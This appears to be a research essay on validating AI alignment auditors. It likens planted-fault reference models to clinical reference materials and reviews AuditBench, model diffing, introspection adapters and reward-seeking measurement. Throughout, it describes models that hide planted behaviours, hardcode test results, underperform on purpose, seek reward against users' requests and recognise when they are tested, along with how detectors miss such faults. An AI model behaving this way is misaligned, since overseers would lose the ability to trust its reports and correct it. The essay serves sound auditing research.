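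An evaluator who calibrated the plain-text tool only on models trained on documents would estimate its sensitivity at about 85%. On models trained by the other method, the estimate would be 31%, even though the 14 behaviours and the original Llama were the same. A likely reason is that the documents were also plain text, so a model continuing plain text tends to reproduce them. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind is most like a future model with a real fault.

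Even a high success rate would have limited meaning, because the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. It would still produce ten guesses about an unknown model, and a developer could not tell from a 58% success rate on AuditBench whether any of them was true. The answer key also omits the oddities that the original Llama already had, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove, so an agent that correctly reports one of these gets no credit.

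### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Researchers can also test a tool without an agent by applying it to a model and having a judge decide whether the output contains enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent sometimes left its tools unused or used them poorly. In two thirds of the audits where it could make a model continue plain text, it never did. For the behaviours that this tool reliably revealed when a helper model operated it, the agent working alone succeeded in only about 15% of runs. When the agent could choose the first words of a reply, which is meant to draw out replies the model would not otherwise give, it often chose words the model was likely to produce anyway.

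In other audits, the tool produced misleading evidence. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. In some audits, the evidence was good but the agent drew the wrong conclusion. One AuditBench model gets peppier as a conversation goes on. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for flattery. For the model that hardcodes test results, a sparse autoencoder showed active features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, yet the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

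The same kind of tool greatly helped when the agent did follow up on its output. One model's responses are sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one run out of 16. With the tool, features about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy, and it identified the behaviour in eight runs.

The instrument to calibrate is therefore the combination of tool, agent and time limit. Error rates measured for a tool alone do not apply to an audit that uses it, and rates measured with one agent may not hold for the next. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a tool's packaging may matter less as agents become more capable. If so, a certificate that stated an auditor's success rate on a reference model would go out of date faster than the model. It would be better to certify only the planted behaviour and let each laboratory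 measure its own auditor's success rate.

### Newer auditors and the limits of the benchmark

AuditBench would be saturated if the best auditors made so few errors that it could no longer distinguish between them. Later results on the same collection suggest that it is nearly saturated for the models trained on documents, but not for the others.

Model diffing, which compares a fine-tuned model with its original, shows the clearest split between models trained on documents and those trained on transcripts. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* applies it to the AuditBench adapters. Singular value decomposition separates each matrix of weight changes into components ranked by strength. The method keeps only the strongest component of each matrix and asks the simplified model 15 general questions about its unusual habits. GPT-5 then makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour from the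 answers. The method succeeded on 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents, but on only 18% to 38% of those trained on transcripts.

According to the post, the strongest component carries the planted behaviour and the weaker ones carry the training against confession, so discarding the weaker ones makes the model confess. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain the split. The models trained on documents had confessed far more readily before they were trained not to, so removing that training could help much more with them. The method also needs the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

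*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports the same pattern and adds a black-box method that performs about as well. The method amplifies the differences between the fine-tuned model's word probabilities and those of a reference model. If the original model is not available, an auditor can use a model with a safety prompt as the reference. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that some researchers consider narrowly fine-tuned models too easy to be a realistic test. This objection applies especially to model diffing, because it examines exactly the changes that fine-tuning made.

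Another line of work trains models to report on themselves. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama, each with a known behaviour, then trained a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter raised the agent's success rate to 59% on the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it. *Introspection Adapters* reports 53% for the next-best tool, but the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its best, perhaps because Sheshadri and colleagues retrained some of the models after finding an error in their data. The lead may therefore be only one point, which means little when the models have only 14 different behaviours among them.

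The adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, so the difficulty is often in telling the true report from the false ones. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* found the adapter prone to misreporting. When the experimenters supplied the beginning of its answer, it misreported almost every time. Shenoy and colleagues partly measured false alarms using the two underperforming models in the UK game. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' responses claimed some deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of responses from similar AuditBench models without that fault. One such response would therefore roughly double the odds that a model is underperforming. That is useful but far from conclusive, and the estimate comes from only two models.

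Shenoy and colleagues also trained the adapter on two AuditBench models that already had their planted behaviour, instead of starting from a clean original. The models then reported the behaviour in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. A developer auditing a new model faces the less favourable case, because a fault from ordinary training is already there when the audit starts.

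In *LoRAcles*, an auditing model takes in another model's adapter weights and answers questions about them. *LoRAcles* trains this auditor on up to 100,000 adapters and reports the best results yet on AuditBench. But the auditor also reports behaviours that aren't there, and it finds only the most obvious changes.

The most recent result is the lowest in absolute terms. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) improved the training of introspection adapters by averaging the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models, which gives the adapter more varied examples to learn from. They tested the method on the AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B and measured the share of self-reports that named the planted behaviour. That share rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, to about 20%. This measure is stricter than allowing ten guesses, so the result cannot be compared directly with the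 59%.

Boëlle and colleagues also found a different order of difficulty. Their gains imply that self-reports were right about 24% of the time for models with transcripts and KTO training, which had been the hardest for the AuditBench agent. For models with documents and KTO training, the figure was below 9%, although the agent's best tool had succeeded on 83% of the Llama versions. Difficulty therefore depends on both the reference model and the auditor, and a certificate that graded its model's difficulty would have to specify the auditor.

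Test models are still useful once every good auditor can find their planted behaviours. Chemists still measure reference materials that every competent laboratory gets right, because a wrong result reveals a fault in the instrument. The AuditBench models trained on documents could serve as a similar routine check. Only the harder AuditBench models can be used to determine which of two good auditors is better.

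AuditBench gives each model one planted behaviour, and some of the newer auditors seem to depend on that. The open replication of the reward-model pleaser has dozens. When Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to it and asked 100 general questions, its answers disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without the adapter, but never the objective behind them. Keeping only the strongest component of the weight changes had worked very well on single behaviours, but it revealed none of the 52 on this kind of model. With the three strongest components, the investigator identified three of the behaviours and began to suspect that reward models were involved.

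Most of this work lacks clean models with comparable training. Kane and colleagues, who look for a suspected behaviour by fine-tuning a model on examples of it, made five matched pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaves only when its system prompt says that nobody will review the responses, and the other never does. Ten standard attacks, with 100 responses from each model, did not distinguish the two. Training 5% of the adjustable weights on blatant examples of the behaviour distinguished them in all five pairs.

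The method also distinguished the original Qwen from all seven AuditBench models that had passed Kane and colleagues' screening, even though the examples were only related to the planted behaviours. If the seven were independent, the lower bound on sensitivity would be 65%. But the original Qwen is a weaker control than a matched model. In a further test of the five misbehaving models, four learned their own behaviour far more readily than the other four behaviours. The exception was a model that leaves long tasks unfinished. All five were slow to learn that behaviour, including the one that already had it.

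### Developers' checks on their own auditors

Anthropic has already tested auditors on models with known behaviours before using them on its own new models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which the company published in July 2025, describes several AI agents that do this auditing. One of them holds many conversations with a model to look for concerning behaviour. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. One of these was the growing peppiness that also appears in AuditBench, and the agent began to show the same enthusiasm.

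Anthropic reported the same agent's findings in its alignment assessment of Claude 4. The agent found that Claude Opus 4 tends to drift into expressions of spiritual bliss in long conversations with another copy of itself. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so the agent can find at least some behaviours that arise in ordinary training. It found seven of the ten planted behaviours, which gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 89% for its sensitivity to behaviours like them. Its sensitivity on Claude 4 can't be estimated in the same way because nobody knows how many behaviours there were to find.

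False alarms matter less for an agent of this kind than they did in the UK game. If it reports that a model drifts into mysticism, a person can read the transcript and repeat the conversation to see whether it happens, so a wrong report wastes some time. An accusation that a model is hiding an ability is harder to check, because the transcript may not show whether it is true. Developers therefore need benign reference models most for auditors that make claims about hidden abilities or motives. For auditors that produce repeatable examples of bad behaviour, reference models are mainly useful for estimating how much the auditors miss.

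AuditBench has been used to test Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing agent, which turns short instructions into long conversations with the model under test. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri with 106 standard instructions on each model and passed the 50 most striking transcripts to their investigator. With these transcripts, successful runs rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 on models that defer too much to users, but fell from 60 to 37 on models with a strong concern for animal welfare. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the models directly only about a third as often. The standard instructions mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, which few AuditBench behaviours involve, so the low overall score reflects the instructions more than the agent. Anyone relying on Petri to find other faults would first need to change the instructions.

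Anthropic's Bloom, released in December 2025, generates behavioural tests from a description of the behaviour a user wants to measure. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, its makers validated it on a small set of model organisms. This kind of check can show that Bloom's scores rise when a behaviour is present, but it cannot cover the open-ended range of behaviours that users might describe. A laboratory that wants to measure an unusual behaviour would do well to plant it in a model first and check whether Bloom's test detects it.

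## Whether results on reference models carry over to real ones

When a laboratory plants a behaviour in a model and checks whether its test finds it, the laboratory learns how the test performs on that model, but a developer wants to know how the test performs on a model with a fault that nobody planted. Clinical chemists have a similar problem. A blood standard is heavily processed, so a method that measures lead correctly in the standard may still be wrong about fresh blood from a patient. A standard that avoids this problem is called commutable.

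### Two methods and one material

*Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) gives the formal definition of commutability, which involves a reference material, two measuring methods and a set of other specified samples, usually from patients. The material is commutable for those two methods if the two methods' results on it are related in nearly the same way as their results on those samples.

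Suppose methods A and B agree on patients' blood, but B reads 10% lower than A on a standard whose value the producer assigned using A. A laboratory that calibrates B against the standard will adjust B upwards by about 11%, making every patient's result about 11% too high, even though the certified value is correct. A third method might read both the standard and the patients' samples just as A does. Commutability is therefore a property of a material and a pair of methods, and a producer who calls a material commutable has to say for which methods.

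To test for it, laboratories measure the material and a few dozen patients' samples with both methods. They calculate the average difference between the methods on the material and the average difference on the patients' samples, and subtract:

*D* = *B*<sub>material</sub> − *B*<sub>patients</sub>.

The standard uncertainty of *D* is the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties, and Linsinger and colleagues multiply it by 1.9 to get a margin. The laboratory also needs a limit on the size of *D*. One recommendation is three eighths of the uncertainty that users can tolerate, because a bias of that size adds little to the total. The material is commutable for that pair of methods if the whole interval around *D* is within the limit, and not commutable if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval straddles the limit, the result is inconclusive.

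An older test checks only whether the material falls within the range predicted from the patients' results. Linsinger and colleagues point out that if two methods agree poorly on patients' samples, this range is so wide that almost any material passes.

Linsinger and colleagues ran the newer test on three certified materials for metals in human blood. The producers had burst the blood cells, added calcium, spiked the blood with metals and freeze-dried it. The team compared these materials with 42 fresh samples, 22 of them spiked to cover the full range of concentrations. The certified values come largely from methods that digest the blood in acid, whereas routine laboratories usually just dilute it. For lead, the low-level material was commutable between digestion and both dilution methods tested. The middle-level material gave an inconclusive result with one dilution method and was not commutable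 with the other. Across all the metals, 16 of 22 assessments were inconclusive. Lead and cadmium are about as well defined as anything a laboratory measures, so we should not expect commutability to be easy to judge for tests of a model's honesty.

### A virus standard that many tests misread

Cytomegalovirus is a common virus that can be dangerous after a transplant, and doctors decide on treatment partly from the amount of viral DNA in a patient's blood. Laboratories used to report results in units that nobody could compare, so the WHO issued an international standard in 2010. The standard is virus grown in cell culture, mostly whole particles, while patients' plasma contains mostly loose fragments of viral DNA, typically shorter than 300 base pairs. Tests differ in how well they extract short fragments and in the length of the DNA sequence they look for, and these differences affect results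 for patients' samples more than results for the standard.

*Commutability of the First World Health Organization International Standard for Human Cytomegalovirus* (2015) reports results from ten tests on the standard and on 50 patients' samples. Depending on the statistical analysis, commutability was poor or absent for up to half of the tests.

Ten years later, Boutolleau, L'Honneur and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-laboratory variability in cytomegalovirus DNA quantification*, sent identical panels of samples to seven laboratories, each with a different test system. Five of the seven systems deviated from the group average by a different amount on the standards than on patients' samples. Boutolleau and colleagues then recalculated all the results with the WHO standard as the common calibrator. The spread of results on the standard fell from about 15-fold to 2.4-fold, but the typical spread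 on patients' samples fell only from about tenfold to sevenfold. Results on the standard therefore overstated how much recalibration had improved agreement on patients' samples.

Whether a standard is commutable can also depend on how a laboratory uses it, including which liquid it dilutes the standard in. Jones, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices*, diluted samples from 20 patients in plasma and in whole blood and got the same results either way. Their test measured the WHO standard correctly in plasma but about 2.5 times too low in whole blood, for reasons they could not identify. A laboratory that calibrated with the whole-blood dilution would overstate its patients' viral loads by the same factor. The same test did not have this problem with a NIST material made of purified viral DNA. Jones and colleagues solved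 the problem by diluting the WHO standard in plasma.

A new batch needs its own check even if the producer repeats the recipe. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* (Deprez, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter procedure. Laboratories measure the old and new batches side by side with samples from at least three patients. The procedure is valid only if the original batch passed a full assessment and the measuring methods have not changed in any important way. Laboratories also have to compare each replacement with that original, because small deviations could otherwise add up from batch to batch. By these rules, retraining a reference model or upgrading the AI agent that audits it would require a new assessment.

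For a reference model, the two methods are counting the planted behaviour and running the detector. The model is commutable for this pair if the detector's score is related to the count in the same way as in models whose faults came from ordinary training. However, a planted fault may resemble the cultured virus, which is uniform and intact, while the virus in a patient is in pieces.

### The same behaviour from seven recipes

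Testing commutability directly requires models with natural faults, but planted models can first show whether a detector works equally well on two models that show the same behaviour equally often. If it finds the behaviour easily in one and hardly at all in the other, the two cannot both match the real models that the detector is meant for. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with their three harmless quirks (about cakes, Italian food and submarines), whose expression rates they had matched.

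They trained 61 models from two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, by seven methods. In six of these, they add the quirk to a finished model using example conversations, synthetic documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO). They train either on the quirk data alone or on the quirk data mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text.

The seventh, integrated preference training, is meant to imitate how a quirk might get into a model by accident. OLMo's developers have published its training data, including 378,301 pairs of preferred and rejected answers for the DPO stage. Szablewski and colleagues started from the version of OLMo from before that stage. They altered or added pairs, less than 2.5% of the total, so that the preferred answer showed the quirk. For the Italian-food quirk, for example, they had a language model rewrite preferred answers to questions about food. They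 then ran the whole stage again. The quirk is therefore a minor feature of a broad training run, with no separate round of training devoted to it.

They made another 96 models by distillation. A "teacher" model that already has the quirk answers a set of prompts, and a clean "student" learns to imitate the answers without seeing the data that gave the teacher its quirk. They paired each OLMo teacher with a Gemma student and each Gemma teacher with an OLMo student, because models built on the same original can pass on traits through hidden patterns in their outputs.

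Four white-box detectors then looked for the quirks, mostly by comparing a model's activations with those of the original. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. The steering method adds the average difference in activations back into the model to exaggerate whatever training changed, and an investigating model reads the results. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translate activations into words. For the oracle and the steering method, the investigating model was not told what the quirk was.

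How easily the detectors found a quirk varied widely with the training method, although the expression rates were about the same. The activation oracle had these average success rates:

| Models | Quirk correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated preference training only | 10.8% |
| Distilled copies, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
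| Distilled copies of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled copies of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled copies of teachers trained by DPO | 5.6% |

The distilled copies were harder to read for every quirk and both base models, with drops of 5 to 55 percentage points. The full comparison covers only the oracle, but the other three detectors showed similar trends on a selection of copies. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models may be easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student learns the quirk from ordinary-sounding answers, so it does not pick up that style.

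Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk, both with the oracle and with steering. The rest of the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk and the detector, and sometimes with the base model. For the submarine quirk, models trained on new synthetic data were generally harder to read than models trained on data adapted from existing collections, even with the same training method and expression rate. The detectors did considerably worse without the original model for comparison, and the differences between training methods changed too. On the Italian-food models, the oracle's success rate varied greatly between training methods when it could compare activations, but hardly at all when it could not.

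The order of the training examples, by contrast, made little difference. Three versions of each cake model, trained on the same data in different orders, got similar scores, so the large gaps between methods are unlikely to be accidents of individual training runs. However, Szablewski and colleagues had the resources to repeat only the cake models, and their detectors did poorly on that quirk, which left less room for scores to vary.

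The results come from models of about one billion weights with harmless quirks, and models matched on expression rate can still behave differently in other ways. Larger models might differ less between training methods. But the argument against a single recipe does not depend on the exact figures. The relation between count and detector score changed with how the makers planted the quirk, so at most some of the recipes can reproduce the relation found in real models, and nobody knows which.

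Real models might also vary just as much among themselves. Most planted models would then pass the older kind of commutability test simply because the natural range is so wide, a weakness that Linsinger and colleagues criticise. An evaluator still couldn't predict the detector's sensitivity on the next model.

### What narrow training leaves behind

An earlier study suggests why directly trained models can be so easy to read. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that they or others had fine-tuned on a narrow subject. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice on one topic, six played a game about a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers alone. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated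 text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

The result was often plainly related to the training subject, though it should have been unrelated. When they translated the difference for the cat-loving model into words, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference for a cake-baking model back into its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced text resembling the title of a baking manual.

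They gave this material to an investigating agent, which could also send five prompts to the model and its original. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but without the material identified it for 39%, and an agent with only the activation differences and no prompts identified it for 82%.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training document is about the same thing, so the model can improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. They tested this by replacing the part of the activations that carried the trace with the original model's values. The models then predicted their own training documents less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

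Ordinary chat training left few traces or none, and moderately specialised training left weaker traces than narrow training did. Minder and colleagues could still read the traces of narrow training when they compared a model with the version from before its chat training, so the much larger change made by chat training did not hide them. A detector that relies on such traces could do very well on narrowly trained reference models and still miss a fault that came from ordinary training.

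The two studies found different effects from mixing unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues found that it removed most of the trace. One part of unrelated text to ten parts of training documents was enough for a large reduction, and at equal parts none of their agents could reliably name the subject. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues used equal parts throughout and found no consistent benefit. Across eight comparisons on OLMo with the activation oracle, mixing clearly lowered the success rate in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four.

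The strength of the behaviour may be part of the explanation. Minder and colleagues kept the number of training documents fixed while they added other text, and their models then absorbed the false facts less well. On Llama 3.2 1B, the trace vanished with the smallest amount of unrelated text they added, but the model's belief in the false facts also weakened. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until mixed and unmixed models showed the quirk about equally often. Strength can't be the whole explanation, because in the other two models that Minder and colleagues tried, the belief weakened much less and the trace still faded. The studies also used different detectors, and the mixing experiments of Minder and colleagues covered only false facts learned from documents. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, makers can't assume that a mixed model is a harder test and would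 have to measure whether it is.

### Does a reference model only need to be harder?

Ward defended worst-case model organisms by arguing that they need to be difficult but don't need to be realistic. If every reference model is at least as hard to catch as a real misaligned model, a detector that catches 80% of the reference models should catch at least 80% of the real ones. This gives the evaluator a lower bound on sensitivity without requiring commutability.

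The argument is valid, but the evidence casts doubt on its premise. Most existing reference models are made by narrow fine-tuning, which leaves traces, so white-box detectors that compare activations probably work better on these models than on real ones.

Difficulty also depends on the detector and the quirk. Mixing in unrelated text lowered the oracle's success on distilled copies of teachers trained on conversations by about 17 points on average, but raised it by about 10 points on copies of teachers trained on documents. A maker who mixed in such text to make the models harder would have made the second group easier. The difficulty ranking of the AuditBench models also changed with the auditor. A model should therefore be called "worst-case" only for a specified detector, just as a reference material is called "commutable" only for a specified pair of methods.

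An evaluator could take the lowest success rate over many recipes as the bound. In the results of Szablewski and colleagues, the lowest group average was 4.8%, for distilled copies of models with integrated training. If a detector had that sensitivity and raised false alarms on 5% of benign models, a clean result would give a developer no assurance about the model. Even this bound may be too high, because Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be harder still to detect, since the signal would be more diffuse.

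Makers also cannot keep making faults harder to detect until they reach the hardest possible case. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors in simple networks are undetectable to anyone with limited computing time, so a bound that covered every possible fault would be zero. An evaluator has to limit the claim to some class of faults and then argue that real faults belong to it, which raises the question of realism again.

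Hard reference models are more useful for ruling detectors out. Szablewski and colleagues recommend adding copies of DPO-trained teachers to benchmarks as difficult cases, since making them takes far less computing than integrated training and requires no access to the original training data. A detector that did well on all the recipes, including this one, would deserve more confidence than one that had passed on a single recipe, but it still would not have a proven minimum sensitivity on real models.

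### A commutability study for detectors

The alternative is to test for commutability as clinical chemists do. Suppose a developer wants to use a probe to estimate how often models deceive their users. A panel with access to the full records slowly and carefully counts the deceptive responses, and the probe gives an estimate for the same responses. The developer can tolerate an error of 8 percentage points, so the limit for *D* is three eighths of that, or 3 points. The figures in this example are invented.

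The developer collects 30 models that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. The probe's estimate for these models is on average 9 points below the panel's count, with a standard deviation of 8 points between models. The developer also measures two reference models, each on six separate sets of prompts, with a standard deviation of 3 points between sets. Reference model P learned its behaviour from example conversations, and reference model Q is a distilled copy.

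| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's estimate minus panel's count | −1 point | −8 points |
| *D*, compared with −9 for natural faults | +8 points | +1 point |
| Interval for *D* | 4.4 to 11.6 | −2.6 to 4.6 |
| Verdict with a limit of ±3 points | Not commutable | Inconclusive |

The uncertainty of *D* is √(8²/30 + 3²/6), or 1.9 points, and the margin is 1.9 times that, or 3.6. A developer who had only model P would think the probe was accurate to within a point, when it misses nine points' worth of deception in natural cases. Model Q looks much better, but the study is too small to justify approving it. Running Q on more prompts would not be enough, because most of the uncertainty comes from variation between the natural models. Even with no uncertainty from the reference model, the developer would need at least 58 natural models to bring the whole interval within the limit.

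A pass would apply only to this probe and this panel's way of counting. If the developer replaced the probe with an auditing agent, model P might be commutable and model Q might not.

### Where the natural samples would come from

Nobody has 30 such models, let alone 58. Chemists can get blood from patients, and they know it is a real sample before they know how much lead it contains. Language-model samples would need faults that nobody had planted, a count of the behaviour that does not depend on the detector under test, and enough variety to represent future models.

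Models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning are the closest candidates for comparison. Researchers have trained models on overt reward hacking and seen them misbehave on prompts unlike any in the training, as MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025. Because the wider misbehaviour is a side effect, such a model is a better comparison sample than one trained on examples of that misbehaviour. But the experimenters arranged for the cheating. If they used similar methods each time, 30 models from such experiments might share artefacts just as 30 fine-tuned models do.

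Other candidates come from developers' own training runs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They used checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from a capabilities-focused run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Nobody planted reward-seeking in these checkpoints. In tests designed to bring it out, the two checkpoints they compared reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In one case, the user asked for an odd number, metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user's request.

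These are natural samples for this purpose, but there are few of them. Checkpoints from one run are like blood drawn from one patient on different days, so even a hundred would be weak evidence about other models. Outside laboratories also can't get the weights. Open models have natural faults too, and anyone can test a detector on those. The Qwen model that claims to have run code when it can't is an example. But such faults are mostly mild, and a false claim about running code may not be a good stand-in for a plan to deceive.

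All the candidates also share a selection problem, because researchers only know about faults that someone noticed in a transcript or a monitor flagged. A collection of known faults therefore leaves out whatever existing methods miss, and a detector's sensitivity measured on it would be too high, as with spectrum bias in early medical studies. For example, Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. That makes the model a good sample of the cheating METR can detect, but not necessarily of the cheating it misses. Chemists avoid this problem by measuring patients' samples with both methods whatever the result. The equivalent would be to examine randomly selected checkpoints in depth, including those nobody suspects.

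A study of five or ten natural models would still be worth doing. It would be too small to show that a reference model is commutable, but it could reveal a large mismatch like that of model P. If *D* were 20 points instead of 8, that many models would be enough to detect it.

### Planting the fault in the model under test

When a sample might disturb a measurement, chemists can also use the method of standard addition, in which they add known amounts of the substance they are measuring to portions of the sample itself. Suppose an instrument gives a reading of 20 for a patient's blood and a reading of 30 after a chemist adds 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre. Each microgram per decilitre raises the reading by 2, so the original blood contained 10 micrograms per decilitre. If something in the blood halved the signal, the readings would be 10 and 15, and the answer would still be 10. The blood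 serves as its own standard, so the chemist doesn't need a separate one that resembles it. The chemist assumes that the reading is proportional to the amount of lead and that the added lead behaves like the lead already there.

A developer could do something similar with a new model by planting a behaviour in copies of it at several strengths and running the detector on each copy. The copies would have the same size, architecture and training history as the model the developer wants to judge. Szablewski and colleagues found that changing the base model sometimes changed which training methods were hardest to detect, and using copies would remove this source of doubt about whether results carry over.

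The chemist's calculation does not carry over, however, because it extrapolates along a straight line to find how much of the substance was there at the start, and planted behaviours do not add up linearly. When Wang and colleagues blended the weights of a biased medical model with those of its original, the bias stayed almost constant at first and then fell sharply. A model with a slight natural tendency to deceive and a planted tendency on top will not necessarily show the sum of the two. The developer can test only whether the detector picks up the planted fault, and how strong the fault has to be before it does. Chemists make a similar check when they measure how much of an added substance a method recovers.

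If the detector misses a strong planted fault in a copy, its clean result on the original is very weak evidence. A success is harder to interpret, because the planted fault is the last thing the copy learned, whereas a natural fault would have developed along with everything else. The copy would also contain traces of narrow training that the original lacks. The order of training can affect a detector, as it did with Shenoy and colleagues' self-reporting adapter. Standard addition therefore accounts for differences between models but not for those between planted and natural faults.

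Højmark and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty. They also alter copies of the model under test, but they plant only a belief and leave the disposition they want to measure as training made it. A model that seeks reward and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers make the model believe that the grader rewards something different from what another authority wants.

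They fine-tune two copies on synthetic documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature *f* and the developer prefers its opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. In most of the experiments, *f* is a trivial matter of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents describe only what each authority prefers and never how AI models respond, so the model cannot simply imitate them. If *R*<sub>1</sub> is the rate at which the first copy shows the feature and *R*<sub>2</sub> the rate for the second copy, the result is

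Δ = ln[*R*<sub>1</sub>/(1 − *R*<sub>1</sub>)] − ln[*R*<sub>2</sub>/(1 − *R*<sub>2</sub>)].

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues use log-odds because a plain difference in rates shrinks when the feature is very common or very rare.

The subtraction also reduces some side effects of fine-tuning. If training on documents of this kind makes both copies more honest, or leaves the same traces in both, much of the effect cancels out. This isn't possible with an ordinary reference model, because it has no second copy to compare against.

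Reference models helped Højmark and colleagues develop their method. They trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please a known authority: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The first version of the method used documents about one authority at a time. It failed on these models because their behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. For example, when a model trained to please the leadership was given documents saying that European law required a certain style, it inferred that the leadership must want that style too. Once the documents set two authorities against each other, the method identified the right one for all three models on a set of short Python tasks. If the researchers hadn't known which authority each model was trained to please, they could easily have taken the first version's results at face value.

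In the task given to the o3 checkpoints, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest and can finish the work only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time after fine-tuning on documents that said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after fine-tuning on documents that said the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap in log-odds was therefore about 0.7 for the earlier checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before fine-tuning as it did after the documents about finishing the task, so its behaviour changed only when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty.

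The increase could instead have occurred because the late checkpoint absorbs beliefs from documents more thoroughly, or connects them better to its work. This is a serious possibility, because Højmark and colleagues report that the models often failed to recall the planted beliefs in some settings. Their programming tests provide partial evidence against it. In those tests they also set pairs of other authorities against each other, such as users against the leadership. Those gaps stayed flat or changed comparatively little during training, while the gaps involving the grader tended to grow. If the late checkpoint were just better at absorbing beliefs, its preferences between the other authorities should probably have become stronger too.

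The method also did well on models that Højmark and colleagues had not made. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This fault was also planted, but the training rewarded cheating and did not involve the quotation marks or other stylistic features in the test.

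Contrasting beliefs can reveal only dispositions that depend on a belief, so the method would not find a backdoor or a habit of flattery. Its results also cover only the kind of task the evaluator tests, which so far has mostly been programming. For reward-seeking, it could supply the independent measurement that a commutability study needs. An evaluator could apply both this method and a cheaper detector to natural checkpoints and planted models, then check whether the two measurements are related in the same way in both groups. The o3 results suggest that methods can diverge on natural checkpoints. The share of transcripts with explicit reasoning about graders was almost the same for both checkpoints, while the gap in the promise task grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The tasks were different, so this is not a proper comparison, but a monitor that counted only explicit reasoning might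 have missed most of the change.

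## Test awareness, automated judges and custody of the models

Unlike the amount of lead in a vial of blood, a language model's behaviour can change when the model recognises that it is being tested. A detector's results on a reference model may therefore not hold for a model that reacts to being tested. The chain from certificate to judgement can also break if the same language model grades both the reference and the audit, or if no suitable organisation keeps and issues the reference models.

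### How often models recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes what the institute has learned from testing models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

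A model that considers that it may be in a test does not necessarily act on that possibility. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, its report on tests of the model, gives a narrower measure. An investigating model examined readouts of Mythos 5.2's internal activations during audits, and a judge model scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic hardly estimates in which direction, or by how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

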